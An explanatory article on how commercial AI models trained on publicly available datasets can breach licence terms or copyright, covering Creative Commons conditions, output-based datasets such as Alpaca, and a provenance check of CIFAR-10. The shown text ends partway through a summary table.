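# Licence violations in commercial AI built on publicly available datasets

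## What is a dataset licence, and what does "publicly available" mean?

A dataset licence sets the terms on which a dataset's maker lets other people copy, use and share it. To train an AI model, a program works through millions or billions of examples from datasets and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, until its outputs improve. Many of the largest collections of text, images and code are on public websites, where anyone, including a company, can easily download them. Some come with a permissive licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use, as long as the user keeps the copyright and licence notices. Other licences forbid commercial use, or require anyone who shares an adapted version to put it under the same terms.

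People use the term "licence violation" for three different things. Someone who re-uploads a dataset may remove or change its licence label. A developer may breach a licence term, for instance by using research-only data in a product. A developer may also infringe copyright by copying a protected work without permission or a legal exception. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a firm that follows a dataset's licence can still infringe the copyright of a photographer whose picture is in the dataset, if the dataset's maker had no right to license that picture.

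### Publicly available and public domain

"Publicly available" describes only access. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) defines a publicly available dataset as one that a third party has compiled and that anyone can download free of charge, whole or in set portions. The Commission warns that the content may still be subject to rights, and that some free or open licences may prohibit model training.

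"Public domain", by contrast, is a legal status. A work is in the public domain if its copyright has expired, never existed or been given up by the owner. Ed Newton-Rex runs Fairly Trained, an organisation that certifies models built on licensed or public-domain data. Axios' *For AI firms, anything "public" is fair game* (2024) reported his complaint that a company calling its data "publicly available" is claiming little more than that it did not hack into anything. Companies still use the phrase. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, wrote that it used "publicly available content obtained from the open internet". In the same statement, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog, it acknowledged that some of its data may be protected by intellectual property rights.

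Developers look beyond the public domain partly because they can find far more data elsewhere. Spawning's *Responsible Dataset Creation and Governance* announced a dataset of 12.4 million captioned images that are in the public domain or under CC0, a waiver of rights. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes a search for Creative Commons images that started with a collection of 100 million images and other media files and yielded roughly 70 million usable images. The CommonPool dataset, which researchers assembled from the open web without regard to licences, has 12.8 billion entries.

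### From web page to product

The AI supply chain is the path from a dataset to a trained model to the application that uses the model. The dataset CommonPool is a convenient example because its makers documented it well. A team from universities, research institutes and companies, including Apple, Google Research and Stability AI, released it in 2023 as part of a benchmark called DataComp. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson et al., 2025) later audited its contents and described who does what along the supply chain.

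A photographer normally owns the copyright in a picture they take. Somebody, perhaps the photographer, an employer or a stranger, uploads it to a website that hosts it under its own terms of service. Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web, copies the page, including the image's address and its alt-text, a short description for people who cannot see the picture.

According to the datasheet in *DataComp* (2023), CommonPool's curators found about 88 billion candidate pairs of image addresses and alt-text in Common Crawl archives from 2014 to 2022. They tried to download about 40 billion of the images and succeeded with 16.8 billion, each a copy of somebody's file. Software then annotated the images, marking faces for blurring, and removed pornographic and toxic material along with images that duplicated the benchmark's test sets. The curators randomly selected 12.8 billion of the remaining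 13.1 billion.

CommonPool is a table of web addresses, captions and technical details, hosted on Hugging Face, and it contains no images. Anyone who wants the images runs a script that fetches each one from its original site, so every user makes a new set of copies. On the dataset's page, the DataComp team tells users that they take on "liabilities related to image downloading and storage".

Compiling a dataset of links can still involve copying protected work, as German courts found in a case about CommonPool's predecessor, the 5.85 billion pairs that the German non-profit LAION published after a similar process. A photographer sued over a single preview image, which LAION had downloaded in 2021 to check against its caption. According to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a translation of the court's press release, the Hamburg appeal court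 held that this download was a reproduction, made without the photographer's consent or a licence from the picture agency. LAION still won because the court found that copyright exceptions covered the copy. The Federal Court of Justice will rule on the photographer's further appeal on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

Training involves further copying. Jones Day's *US Copyright Office Issues Guidance on Generative AI Training* (2025) reports the Office's account that developers copy the dataset to fast storage before training, then temporarily copy the works again each time they feed the model a batch. The Office considers that this copying could be infringement on its face, though a defence such as fair use (the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission) might still excuse it.

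Whether a model's weights contain copies of its training data is in dispute. Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Releases "Pre-Publication Version" of Report on Copyright Issues* explains that the Office thinks they can, if the model has memorised a work closely enough for a machine to reproduce it. A Munich court reached a similar conclusion in 2026 about songs in the music generator Suno, comparing the model to an MP3 file. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) notes that the Munich ruling contradicts an English one in the picture agency Getty's case against Stability AI.

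LAION trained an image-recognition model on DataComp-1B, a filtered subset of CommonPool with 1.4 billion pairs, and put the weights on Hugging Face under the MIT licence, a permissive licence written for software. LAION's *Model card for CLIP ViT-L-14 trained DataComp-1B* describes any deployed use, commercial or not, as out of scope. For a related model, LAION's *Model card for CLIP-ViT-L-14-CommonPool.XL-s13B-b90K* contains only a title, two tags and the MIT label. Mixpeek's *CLIP-ViT-L-14-DataComp.XL-s13B-b90K* offers the DataComp-1B model as a component of the company's data-processing service. The MIT licence permits this, so the listing isn't evidence of a breach. But the MIT label covers only the weights, and the terms for the pictures are on the websites they came from.

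### Who holds which rights

The oldest layer of rights in a dataset is the copyright in each photo, text or file. It belongs to the author, or to whoever acquired it from the author, and arises without registration. The Berne Convention, the copyright treaty that binds nearly every country, forbids its members to make the protection of foreign works depend on formalities. A licence is a grant of permission, so without one a user may do only what the exceptions in copyright law allow. Courts occasionally infer narrow consent from the act of posting something online, as Germany's Federal Court of Justice did in 2010 for thumbnails in Google's image search, but this is much more limited than a general permission to reuse the work. The same default applies to a whole dataset that its maker uploaded without terms, to the extent that the maker holds rights in it.

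That last condition is often the hard part. The maker of a dataset can own copyright in the selection and arrangement of the material and in the annotations, but only if these involve some creativity. In 1991 the US Supreme Court refused protection to an alphabetical telephone directory. Descriptions that experts wrote by hand are a good candidate for copyright, and a stronger one than a table that software filled from a web crawl. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an audit of more than 1,800 text datasets, stresses that the question needs a case-by-case answer. It also observes that most developers appear to assume that they alone own their datasets.

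European law also grants a database right to a maker who has invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents, even if the work involved no creativity. The maker can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of the database for fifteen years. The United States has no equivalent. Benjamin, Gagnon and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Standardization of Data Licenses*, remark that the university researchers who compiled the field's early datasets could arguably have infringed this right, or copyright, in some countries.

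Contracts are different because they bind only those who agreed to them. A site may require visitors to accept terms before downloading, and those terms can restrict even material in which nobody owns copyright. Website terms can also prohibit crawling. The picture agency in the LAION case, for example, had prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". Courts disagree on whether a crawler's operator can be said to have agreed to such terms without clicking "accept".

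CommonPool has most of these layers in one download. The DataComp team distributes the table under CC BY 4.0, a permissive Creative Commons licence that requires credit, and states that the images are "under their own copyrights". CC BY 4.0 covers only rights that the licensor has authority to license, so the team could not use it to license other people's images. The same limit applies to the captions in the table, since they are the work of whoever wrote the original websites, and a long caption may be original enough for copyright. The curators answered the datasheet's question about third-party restrictions on the data with "We do not copyright samples in the dataset", which does not say whether any third party had imposed restrictions.

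Later users add material under further licences. Apple's *Dataset Card for DataComp-12M* covers a subset to which Apple added captions and other metadata. Apple's own licence governs the additions, CC BY 4.0 governs DataComp's table, and the images remain under their own copyrights. The licence field at the top of the card, the part a search filter is most likely to pick up, reads "other".

CommonPool's licence permits uses that its curators advise against. In the datasheet, they call the collection a "research artifact" for academic exploration and describe building widely used products on it as "incredibly irresponsible". But CC BY 4.0 allows commercial use, as Hong and colleagues point out, and a recommendation in a datasheet is not a licence condition. A firm that trains a product on CommonPool and credits the curators goes against their advice but does not appear to breach their licence.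 The firm's legal exposure is to the owners of the images and the sites that host them.

Data protection law can apply to personal data in a dataset, whatever the copyright licence allows. The person in a photograph is usually not its copyright owner, and CC BY 4.0 expressly excludes privacy and publicity rights. Hong and colleagues found credit card and passport numbers in CommonPool. They estimated that it includes at least 136,000 images of résumés and that its face-blurring tool misses at least 100 million real faces.

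### The families of licence

Mahari and colleagues sort dataset licences by three conditions that matter to someone training a model: whether use is limited to academic or non-commercial purposes, whether the user must credit the source, and whether adapted versions must carry the same terms, which is known as share-alike. All three conditions apply to *MIDAL* (2026), a dataset of images from mathematics teaching with written descriptions. The table gives one example from each of the main families of licence.

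| Family | Example | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Creative Commons | *MIDAL*, under CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 | Credit; no commercial use; share-alike |
| Open Data Commons | OpenStreetMap, under the Open Database License | Credit; share-alike for adapted databases in public use |
| Community Data License Agreement | TinyStories, machine-written children's stories, under the Sharing version | Anyone who passes on the data keeps the agreement; results of computing on it are free of conditions |
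| Software licences on data | GSM8K, OpenAI's school mathematics problems, under MIT | Keep the copyright notice and licence text |
| Custom research-only terms | ImageNet, labelled photographs | Non-commercial research and education only; users accept the terms before access |
| Licences with rules on use | Dolma, a text collection from the Allen Institute for AI, as first released in 2023 | No use for listed purposes, such as military surveillance |

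Licence families differ in how well they suit data. Creative Commons wrote its licences with creative works in mind, while Open Data Commons and the Linux Foundation, which publishes the Community Data License Agreement, wrote theirs for databases. The MIT licence covers "the Software" and its documentation but does not mention data, though Mahari and colleagues found that dataset makers increasingly use software licences. Terms can also change after release, so the date of a download can matter. The Allen Institute, for example, moved Dolma to an Open Data Commons licence in 2024.

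A standard licence does not always state every condition of use either. *MIDAL* draws only on sources under Creative Commons licences, but one of them, the textbook publisher OpenStax, requires prior permission to train large language models on its books. OpenStax gave that permission before the dataset was built, but the permission may not extend to everyone who downloads it.

Licence terms can be unclear even to a careful reader. Benjamin and colleagues ask whose purpose decides whether a use is commercial. A company's employee may be doing fundamental research, a university may later patent its researchers' findings, and a firm may train a model for a charity and then want to use it elsewhere. "Research only" is also unclear, since product development usually starts with research. Share-alike terms worry Benjamin and colleagues more. A researcher who merges a share-alike dataset with others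 may have to put the combined dataset under the same licence. They also consider it highly uncertain whether a model's weights legally count as a derivative work, in which case the share-alike term would cover the weights too.

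## In what ways can building a commercial model breach a dataset's licence?

A firm that builds a model copies a dataset's files, trains on them, and may pass the data on. It then either runs the model as a service or publishes the weights. Most licence terms apply to only some of these acts, so a firm can comply at one stage and breach the licence at the next.

### Which acts bring the terms into play

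Creative Commons argues in a primer on AI training that developers have to comply with its licences only where copyright requires permission for what they are doing. Under a clause in the licences, someone who relies on an exception such as fair use does "not need to comply with its terms and conditions". So a firm can disregard a non-commercial term without breaching the licence, provided a court would agree that its training was fair use.

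Where a developer needs permission to use a dataset, attribution, share-alike and no-derivatives terms apply only when somebody publicly shares the material or an adaptation of it. A firm that trains in private on CC BY data therefore does not yet have to credit anyone. The non-commercial term applies to every use that needs permission, so a firm using CC BY-NC data to train a product may breach the licence when it first copies the data, before it has a model.

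Creative Commons also gives stricter advice for developers who would rather not depend on these distinctions. It advises them to link to the source of the dataset, or to the individual work where their system can trace an output to it. If they share a model trained on share-alike data, it advises using the same licence. It also advises them to keep non-commercial data out of anything done for gain, from the first copy to the release of the model, and not to train on no-derivatives material. Creative Commons says this advice probably goes further than either copyright or the licences require, so a firm that departs from it isn't necessarily in breach.

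Creative Commons left its advice to people choosing a licence for their work substantially unchanged in *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem*, posted in September 2026. Its *CC License Guidance* gives the reason that a stricter licence may restrict what people can do with a work without preventing AI use, because many AI uses may fall outside copyright.

### Commercial use of non-commercial data

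Training a product on data released for non-commercial use is the most obvious breach. Creative Commons grants the right to copy and share material under its BY-NC-SA 4.0 licence "for NonCommercial purposes only", and defines non-commercial as "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation".

When drafting version 4.0 of its licences, Creative Commons moved the non-commercial term from the list of conditions into the grant of rights, because it was "a major limitation on the license grant". A firm that copies protected data for a commercial purpose therefore has no permission to make that copy and, unless an exception applies, infringes copyright as well as breaching the licence.

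Whether a purpose is commercial depends on the use, not the user, according to Creative Commons' *NonCommercial interpretation*. A company can use data licensed for non-commercial use if its purpose isn't mainly commercial, and a charity can breach the term by selling something. The definition of non-commercial use includes the word "primarily" because no activity is completely separate from commerce. A firm that trains a chatbot on the data and sells subscriptions seems clearly in breach. A company laboratory that uses the data to test a method for a published paper is harder to classify, since the paper may also help sell the company's products.

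Mixing non-commercial data into a larger collection doesn't remove the restriction on commercial use. Creative Commons gives the example of an essay under a non-commercial licence, which nobody may include in a book sold commercially, even if it fills only a few pages. The same reasoning seems to apply to a dataset that makes up one per cent of a training mix, because the firm still copies it for the same commercial purpose as the rest. Creative Commons' *Content mining* applies the restriction to automated analysis in general, stating that where mining needs permission, nobody may mine non-commercial material primarily for commercial purposes.

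In a 2009 survey reported in Creative Commons' *Defining Noncommercial report published*, 87% of creators and 85% of users found the licences' definition of noncommercial use the same as their own or compatible with it. This is weak evidence about AI, because people can agree on a definition and still disagree about whether training a model falls under it.

American appeal courts have applied the non-commercial term in two cases about photocopying. Great Minds, a non-profit, sells a school mathematics curriculum as books and also offers it free under CC BY-NC-SA 4.0. School districts paid FedEx shops to copy the free version, and Great Minds sued FedEx for copyright infringement in 2016 after it refused to pay royalties. The Second Circuit ruled for FedEx in *Great Minds v. FedEx Office & Print Services, Inc* (2018). Nobody disputed that the schools' own use was non-commercial. The licence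 did not address whether schools could hire someone to make the copies, and the court held that ordinary agency law allowed them to, unless the licence clearly ruled this out. The judges saw no reason to treat a school that pays a copy shop differently from one whose staff make the copies. Authors Alliance (2020), an organisation for authors who want their work widely read, describes a parallel ruling from the Ninth Circuit.

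By analogy, a university could probably rent a cloud company's chips to train a research model on non-commercial data, even though the cloud company profits from the rental. The ruling is much less helpful to a firm that trains a model for itself, because FedEx conceded that its copying was commercial and would have breached the licence had FedEx itself been a licensee. The Second Circuit also noted that FedEx sold copying services, not ready-made copies of the curriculum. A contractor that trains a model for a school and then sells the same model to other customers would struggle to argue that it was only the school's agent.

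The purpose of a use can also change over time, which did not happen in either case. Suppose a university trains a model on non-commercial data for research and publishes the weights, and a firm later sells access to the model. Benjamin and colleagues, who raise a similar hypothetical, ask whether anyone could reclassify a use that was non-commercial at the start. They point out that the dataset's administrator may have a financial incentive to reinterpret the terms. The Creative Commons definition depends on what a use is intended for, which suggests judging the university's copying by its purpose at the time. The university may have breached the term when it trained the model if it planned a spin-off company from the beginning, but the training was probably within the licence if the idea came later.

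The firm may never have used the dataset itself. If it only runs the published weights, it can breach the dataset's licence only if the weights contain a copy or adaptation of the data, which is in dispute. If it fine-tunes the model further on the dataset, it makes new copies for a commercial purpose, and the university's noncommercial purpose does not cover them. A developer who followed Creative Commons' stricter advice would avoid both situations, because that advice rules out commercial gain at every stage up to the release of the model.

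Research-only terms can be narrower than non-commercial ones. ImageNet's terms allow use "only for non-commercial research and educational purposes", so a charity that built a free public service on the photographs could breach them without earning anything. Researchers who work for companies can use the dataset under these terms, which also bind their employers.

### Missing credit and notices

A firm usually breaches attribution and notice terms by redistributing data, for example by uploading a cleaned version of a dataset without the required notices. Anyone who shares material under a Creative Commons licence that requires credit must keep the creators' names, the copyright notice and the licence notice, if the licensor supplied them, and must indicate any changes. The MIT licence requires its copyright and permission notice in "all copies or substantial portions of the Software". A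 firm that tags its upload of MIT-licensed data "MIT" but omits the licence text breaches the licence, even though MIT allows nearly everything else. Using a permissive label without including what the licence requires is called permissive-washing.

It is less clear how much credit is enough. Under the Creative Commons licences, a firm may comply "in any reasonable manner based on the medium, means, and context", such as by linking to a page with the required information. One link could therefore cover thousands of contributors, unless an earlier uploader removed their names and the page no longer lists them.

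A firm may also share training data through its model's outputs. An answer that draws loosely on thousands of training examples probably doesn't share any of them. But if an answer reproduces a distinctive paragraph from one example, the firm may be sharing that paragraph and may owe its author credit.

Under version 4.0 of the Creative Commons licences, a breach automatically ends the user's permission. The permission returns if the user cures the breach within 30 days of discovering it, although the licensor can still seek remedies for the breach. A firm can add a missing credit in minutes, but it is much less clear how it could cure a commercial training run on non-commercial data, since deleting the files leaves the trained model in place.

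### Share-alike and no-derivatives terms

Under a Creative Commons share-alike term, anyone who shares an adapted version must use a licence "with the same License Elements", meaning the same combination of conditions, or one that Creative Commons has approved as equivalent. A firm that translates a CC BY-SA dataset breaks this term if it publishes the translation under Apache-2.0, but not if it keeps the translation to itself.

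Share-alike terms partly answer Benjamin and colleagues' concern about merged datasets where the European database right applies. If a firm puts a substantial part of a share-alike database into its own database and then shares the result, the new database counts as an adaptation, and the firm must license it on the same terms. The rule does not cover the individual items in the new database.

Szkalej and Senftleben (2024), in *Mapping the Impact of Share Alike/Copyleft Licensing on Machine Learning*, examined the rest of the process under EU law. Under their test, something made from a work is an adaptation if it retains protected features of the original. A curated training dataset can easily meet this test because the works are still in it. Even if formatting and cleaning are only technical modifications, which the licences do not treat as adaptation, Szkalej and Senftleben argue that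 the share-alike duty would survive because the original terms stay attached to the original material.

They think a trained model is unlikely to be an adaptation. They describe it as "a giant collection of data points and vectors" and argue that share-alike terms do not apply to it as long as it contains no protected traces of the works. That condition may matter more since the Munich court's 2026 finding about songs in Suno's model. If a model has memorised a share-alike work, the share-alike term would seem to apply to the model under their test.

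Breaking a share-alike term can also affect developers further along the AI supply chain. Suppose a curator publishes CC BY-SA works under some other licence and a developer trains on them. The EU's text and data mining exception, which allows copying for automated analysis, requires lawful access to the works. Szkalej and Senftleben argue that the curator's breach is likely to prevent the developer from showing lawful access, so the developer could lose the exception. They acknowledge that the meaning of lawful access is still under discussion.

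Szkalej and Senftleben also suggest how licensors could extend share-alike terms to models. EU law lets rightholders opt out of the general text and data mining exception, so a licensor could opt out and then permit training only if the developer releases the model on share-alike terms. This would need new licence terms and a change of approach, because the current Creative Commons licences do not impose this condition and their drafters deliberately left copyright exceptions intact.

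No-derivatives terms are less restrictive than their name suggests. CC BY-ND 4.0 allows users to "produce and reproduce, but not Share, Adapted Material". A firm may therefore translate or annotate such a dataset in private and train a commercial model on the result. It breaches the licence if it publishes the translated dataset, and perhaps if it publishes the model's weights, if they count as an adaptation. Creative Commons advises against training on such material at all, which is much stricter than the licence text. Version 3.0 did not let users make private adaptations, so a firm needs to check which version applies.

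### Forbidden redistribution and rules on use

Creative Commons licences all allow redistribution in some form, but many custom licences forbid it. One example is the licence for CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces from the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Users agree not to "further copy, publish or distribute" any part of the dataset, except to make copies for internal use at a single site within one organisation. A company breaks this term if it publishes the photographs online, even if it never trains a model on them. It may also break the term by copying the dataset to data centres in several countries, depending on what counts as a site.

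Chen, Yoshida and Takada (2023), in *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning*, also count the continued use of a withdrawn dataset as a licence violation. Their examples are the face photograph collections MS-Celeb-1M, withdrawn after a dispute over portrait rights, and MegaFace, withdrawn after its competition ended. This seems too broad as a general rule. Creative Commons licences are irrevocable, so people who already have a dataset keep their licence when the licensor stops distributing it. Custom terms can reserve a right to end access, as ImageNet's do, so whether continued use is a violation depends on the terms each user accepted.

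Some licences restrict what a model may be used for, as Dolma's first licence did with military surveillance. A firm could train on Dolma lawfully and breach the licence years later by selling the model to a defence ministry for surveillance. The restriction may be harder to enforce against a customer who buys the model without seeing Dolma or its licence. Running a model doesn't normally involve copying its training data, so copyright may give Dolma's maker little control over the customer. The maker could still have a contract claim against the firm that accepted the licence.

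### Datasets made from another model's outputs

Developers often use one model to write training examples for another. Many providers of commercial models prohibit this if the new model would compete with theirs. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT and its other services for individuals, forbid users to "Use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI". OpenAI's *Business terms* impose a similar ban on business customers, which OpenAI's *Services Agreement* makes subject to a "Permitted Exception". These documents can affect what people may do with a dataset, although none of them is a dataset licence.

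Alpaca is an early example. Researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 instructions with answers, then fine-tuned Meta's language model LLaMA on them. Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023) prohibits any commercial use and gives three reasons: LLaMA's non-commercial licence, OpenAI's ban on competing models, and the lack of adequate safety measures. In the project's repository, Stanford Alpaca, the researchers put the dataset under CC BY-NC 4.0 and added that models trained on it "should not be used outside of research purposes".

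The licence may provide less protection than the researchers intended. According to an article in ERCIM News, a magazine for European computer scientists, outputs generated without sufficient human input fall outside copyright and so cannot carry a Creative Commons licence. If that is right, the non-commercial term may cover little more than what the Stanford researchers wrote or creatively selected. The sentence about trained models is not part of CC BY-NC 4.0, and Creative Commons holds that a licensor's own statements about what "non-commercial" means never become part of the licence.

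OpenAI's terms are a contract, and the 2026 version describes itself as an agreement "between you and OpenAI". The Stanford researchers accepted the terms when they used OpenAI's service, but a firm that downloads the Alpaca dataset from a public website does not accept them by doing so. OpenAI would also struggle to rely on copyright against that firm, because under its current terms it assigns any rights it has in an output to the user who generated it. OpenAI might still have a claim in tort, for instance if the firm had persuaded an OpenAI customer to generate the data in breach of contract.

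Many AI firms have OpenAI accounts, so they have accepted the ban for their own use of the service. The OpenAI terms define "Output" as what a user receives in response to that user's input, and elsewhere they refer separately to "other users' output", so a firm with an account could argue that the ban doesn't cover a dataset that Stanford generated. OpenAI could reply that this reading would defeat the purpose of the ban, since any two firms could exchange data. It is also unclear which models "compete with OpenAI". A general chatbot surely does, but a model that only sorts a hospital's letters might not.

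WizardCoder, a programming model released in 2023 by researchers at Microsoft and Hong Kong Baptist University, is a further step removed. Its developers had an OpenAI chat model write harder versions of the exercises in Code Alpaca, a set of 20,000 programming exercises that another developer had generated from an OpenAI model using Alpaca's method. They used the results to fine-tune StarCoder, an openly available model, and released the first WizardCoder under StarCoder's licence, which allows commercial use except for a list of prohibited purposes. A firm that sells a service built on WizardCoder can comply with that licence in full. The licence does not settle whether the people who generated the data broke their agreement with OpenAI, but if they did, the firm did not commit that breach by downloading the weights.

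### No licence, or a licence from the wrong person

A dataset without a licence has no terms to breach, but copyright still applies by default. A firm that trains on one when its training needs permission therefore usually infringes copyright, though it breaks no licence. CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small labelled photographs, has no licence on its makers' website. Some developers treat such datasets as free to use, since their makers set no conditions and presumably posted the data for others to use. Chen and colleagues take the cautious view that without a licence nobody can determine whether commercial use is allowed.

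A licence from someone who had no right to grant it offers little protection. Suppose somebody collects newspaper articles without permission and uploads them under CC BY. A firm that uses the articles and credits the uploader complies with the licence but still has no permission from the newspapers. Its good faith may reduce the damages in an American court but does not excuse the infringement. The firm may also have little recourse against the uploader, because the licence disclaims any warranty of title and limits the uploader's liability as far as the law allows.

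If someone re-uploads a CC BY-NC dataset with an MIT tag, the non-commercial term still applies, because the uploader cannot give away rights that belong to the original maker. Under the Creative Commons licences, everyone who receives the material is licensed directly by the original licensor, on the original terms. A firm that trusts the MIT tag and trains a product on the data may therefore breach a term it has never seen. Audits have found that such labelling errors are common.

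### One model, four datasets

A hypothetical firm sells a customer-service assistant built by fine-tuning a language model on four datasets of written questions and answers. One dataset is licensed under CC BY 4.0, one under CC BY-SA 4.0 and one under CC BY-NC 4.0, while the fourth has no licence. In this example, each dataset's maker owns the copyright in the text, and no exception covers the training. At first the firm keeps the model on its own servers and customers receive only answers. A year later it publishes the weights.

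| Dataset | Model stays on the firm's servers | Firm publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| CC BY | Attribution, only if answers reproduce protected text | Attribution, if the weights contain protected text |
| CC BY-SA | Attribution, as for CC BY; share-alike, if answers adapt protected text | Attribution, as for CC BY; share-alike, if the weights are an adaptation |
| CC BY-NC | Non-commercial term, from the first copy; attribution, as for CC BY | Non-commercial term again, and attribution, if the weights contain protected text |
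| No licence | No term to breach; copyright infringement, from the first copy | No term to breach; further infringement, if the weights contain protected text |

While the model stays on the firm's servers, the firm faces little risk of a claim from the makers of the CC BY and CC BY-SA datasets. Their licences allow copying for any purpose, and an assistant that answers in its own words does not share their data. The CC BY-NC dataset is a problem as soon as the firm copies it to build a product, and copying the unlicensed dataset immediately exposes the firm to an infringement claim. Deleting these two datasets after training would not undo the copying.

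If the firm publishes the weights, the disputed question of what they contain affects all four rows. The firm can easily reduce the attribution risk by crediting the makers and linking to their datasets. Share-alike is more difficult. If the weights are an adaptation of the CC BY-SA dataset, the firm must release them under CC BY-SA or an approved equivalent, which would let anyone use them commercially. If they are also an adaptation of the CC BY-NC dataset, the firm has no right to permit commercial use. Creative Commons advises that nobody may combine CC BY-SA and CC BY-NC material in one adaptation, so the firm would need separate permission from at least one of the makers. Releasing the weights for free wouldn't necessarily satisfy the non-commercial term, since a firm may publish a model mainly to attract customers.

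If an exception covers the training, however, the firm could copy all four datasets for training without breaching a licence or infringing copyright. The firm would still need an exception or permission for any protected text that appeared in the assistant's answers or in the published weights.

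## How is the licence of a single dataset traced and checked?

Unlike the firm in the four-dataset example, which knew every licence and who owned the text, a real developer usually starts with a download link, perhaps with a licence tag, and has to find out the rest. In *Can I use this publicly available dataset to build commercial AI software?* (2021, last revised April 2022), Rajbahadur and colleagues proposed a method for commercial products in which an engineer gathers the facts about a dataset and a lawyer works out what those facts allow. They tried it on six widely used image datasets.

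They argue that the checks software firms run on open-source code do not carry over to data. Open-source code mostly comes under standard licences, but dataset makers often write their own terms, which may leave a user's rights and duties unclear. A dataset may also be on several sites and combine material from sources with different licences.

### What the engineer collects

The engineer first looks for the dataset's provenance, meaning where it originated, who made it and on what terms they released it. The terms on the maker's own page count for more than the label on a copy, because whoever uploaded the copy may have guessed the licence. The licence on a program that downloads the data can also mislead. *LARP* (2025), a machine-learning paper that documents the terms of its datasets, notes that many loading programs for Tiny ImageNet, a small version of ImageNet, have permissive licences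 such as MIT, which cover only the code. *LARP* found no licence for Tiny ImageNet itself and treated its pictures as subject to ImageNet's terms.

The engineer then traces the dataset's lineage, the chain of earlier datasets, websites and works it was built from. The maker's paper or website often names the immediate sources. The engineer repeats the search for each of these, and for their sources in turn. For a website, the engineer uses the terms in force when the dataset's maker collected the data. These may have changed since, so the engineer often needs an archived copy.

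### How the lawyer reads the terms

The documents the lawyer has collected describe permission in different words. To compare them, Rajbahadur and colleagues use a table from the Montreal Data License, which Benjamin and colleagues proposed in 2019 as a standard for people who release datasets. Benjamin and colleagues criticise existing licences for permitting or forbidding "use" as though it were a single act. Their licence splits use into ten rights, each of which a dataset's maker can grant or withhold.

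| Right | What the user may do |
|---|---|
| Access | View, download and evaluate the data |
| Labelling | Add tags or other descriptions |
| Distribute | Pass the data on to others |
| Represent | Turn the data into a substitute that has the same effect |
| Benchmark | Train or test models to measure them, without reusing the trained model |
| Research | Create or improve models, for further research only |
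| Publish | Give those models to others, for research or publication only |
| Internal use | Use the models and their outputs inside the firm for any purpose |
| Output commercialisation | Sell the outputs, but keep the model |
| Model commercialisation | Sell the model or build it into a product |

Benjamin and colleagues illustrate the table with a database of past share prices. A firm with the internal-use right can train a model on the prices and trade with its own money, for profit, but cannot give the predictions to anyone else. With the output commercialisation right, it can sell predictions through an online service or trade with its customers' money. It needs the model commercialisation right to sell copies of the model.

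Most existing licences make no such distinctions, so the lawyer has to decide which rights a phrase like "non-commercial purposes" still allows. It almost certainly rules out selling the model, and probably also trading for the firm's own profit. "Academic use" is harder to translate into specific rights. Benjamin and colleagues think that licensors who use it often mean something like their publish right, which a company's researchers could also use.

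Rajbahadur and colleagues extended the table so that the lawyer records duties, such as giving credit, alongside rights. The lawyer fills in one table for the dataset's own licence and one for each source, then combines them, keeping a right only if every source allows it. The lawyer then compares the combined table with the product the firm wants to build.

### CIFAR-10 worked through

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as "frog" and "truck". It dates from 2009, and the University of Toronto still hosts it. On the official page, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, Krizhevsky asks users to cite a technical report but states no licence.

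People who check only Krizhevsky's CIFAR-10 page draw different conclusions from its lack of a stated licence. *LARP* takes it to mean that CIFAR-10 should be used only for non-commercial research. Chen and colleagues, in their survey of image datasets, treated a request for citation as leaving commercial use "unknown". *When Branch-Local Shunting Helps* (2026), a paper on models of nerve cells, records only that the distribution page states no standalone licence. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *CIFAR-10* page, however, which many developers would reasonably trust, gives the licence as CC BY 4.0. Nothing on Krizhevsky's page supports that label, and a developer who relied on it would think that commercial use was allowed as long as they gave credit.

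Rajbahadur and colleagues next trace where CIFAR-10's images came from. Krizhevsky describes the dataset as a labelled subset of 80 Million Tiny Images. Researchers at MIT and New York University had gathered that larger collection from seven search engines and photo sites: AltaVista, Ask, Cydral, Flickr, Google, Picsearch and Webshots. The engineer therefore has to find the terms that each service had when the images were collected, although several of the services no longer exist.

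The parent dataset is no longer available either. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reported in 2020 that the dataset's creators had withdrawn it because of racist and other offensive labels, and had asked researchers to delete their copies. The request was about the content and was not a licence term, and Toronto continued to distribute CIFAR-10. But an engineer who wants to check the parent dataset's terms now has to rely on its paper and archived pages.

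The lawyer can then fill in the tables. Krizhevsky's request for citation adds a duty but does not expressly grant any rights. The remaining entries come from the archived terms of the seven sites. The strictest term governs, so one site that allowed only personal or non-commercial use is enough to remove the commercial rights. Rajbahadur and colleagues removed those rights from the combined table and concluded that a firm using CIFAR-10 in a commercial product risks a licence violation.

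Tracing individual pictures would be more precise. Krizhevsky's page has a file that links each picture in a sister dataset, CIFAR-100, to its entry in 80 Million Tiny Images, with a zero for any picture that came from elsewhere. The page has no such file for CIFAR-10.

### The six datasets

Rajbahadur and colleagues applied the method to five other datasets. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and Cityscapes contains street scenes for research on self-driving cars. MS COCO has photographs of everyday scenes with annotations describing the objects in them. FFHQ has 70,000 pictures of faces from Flickr, and VGGFace2 has more than 3.3 million face pictures of 9,131 people.

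Three rights in the Montreal table matter most to a commercial firm: distributing the data, selling a model's outputs and selling the model. The next table applies the strictest-term rule to these uses. "Not cleared" means nobody in the chain has clearly given the firm permission.

| Dataset | Main terms | Distribute the data commercially | Sell outputs | Sell the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Request to cite; terms of seven source sites | Not cleared | Not cleared | Not cleared |
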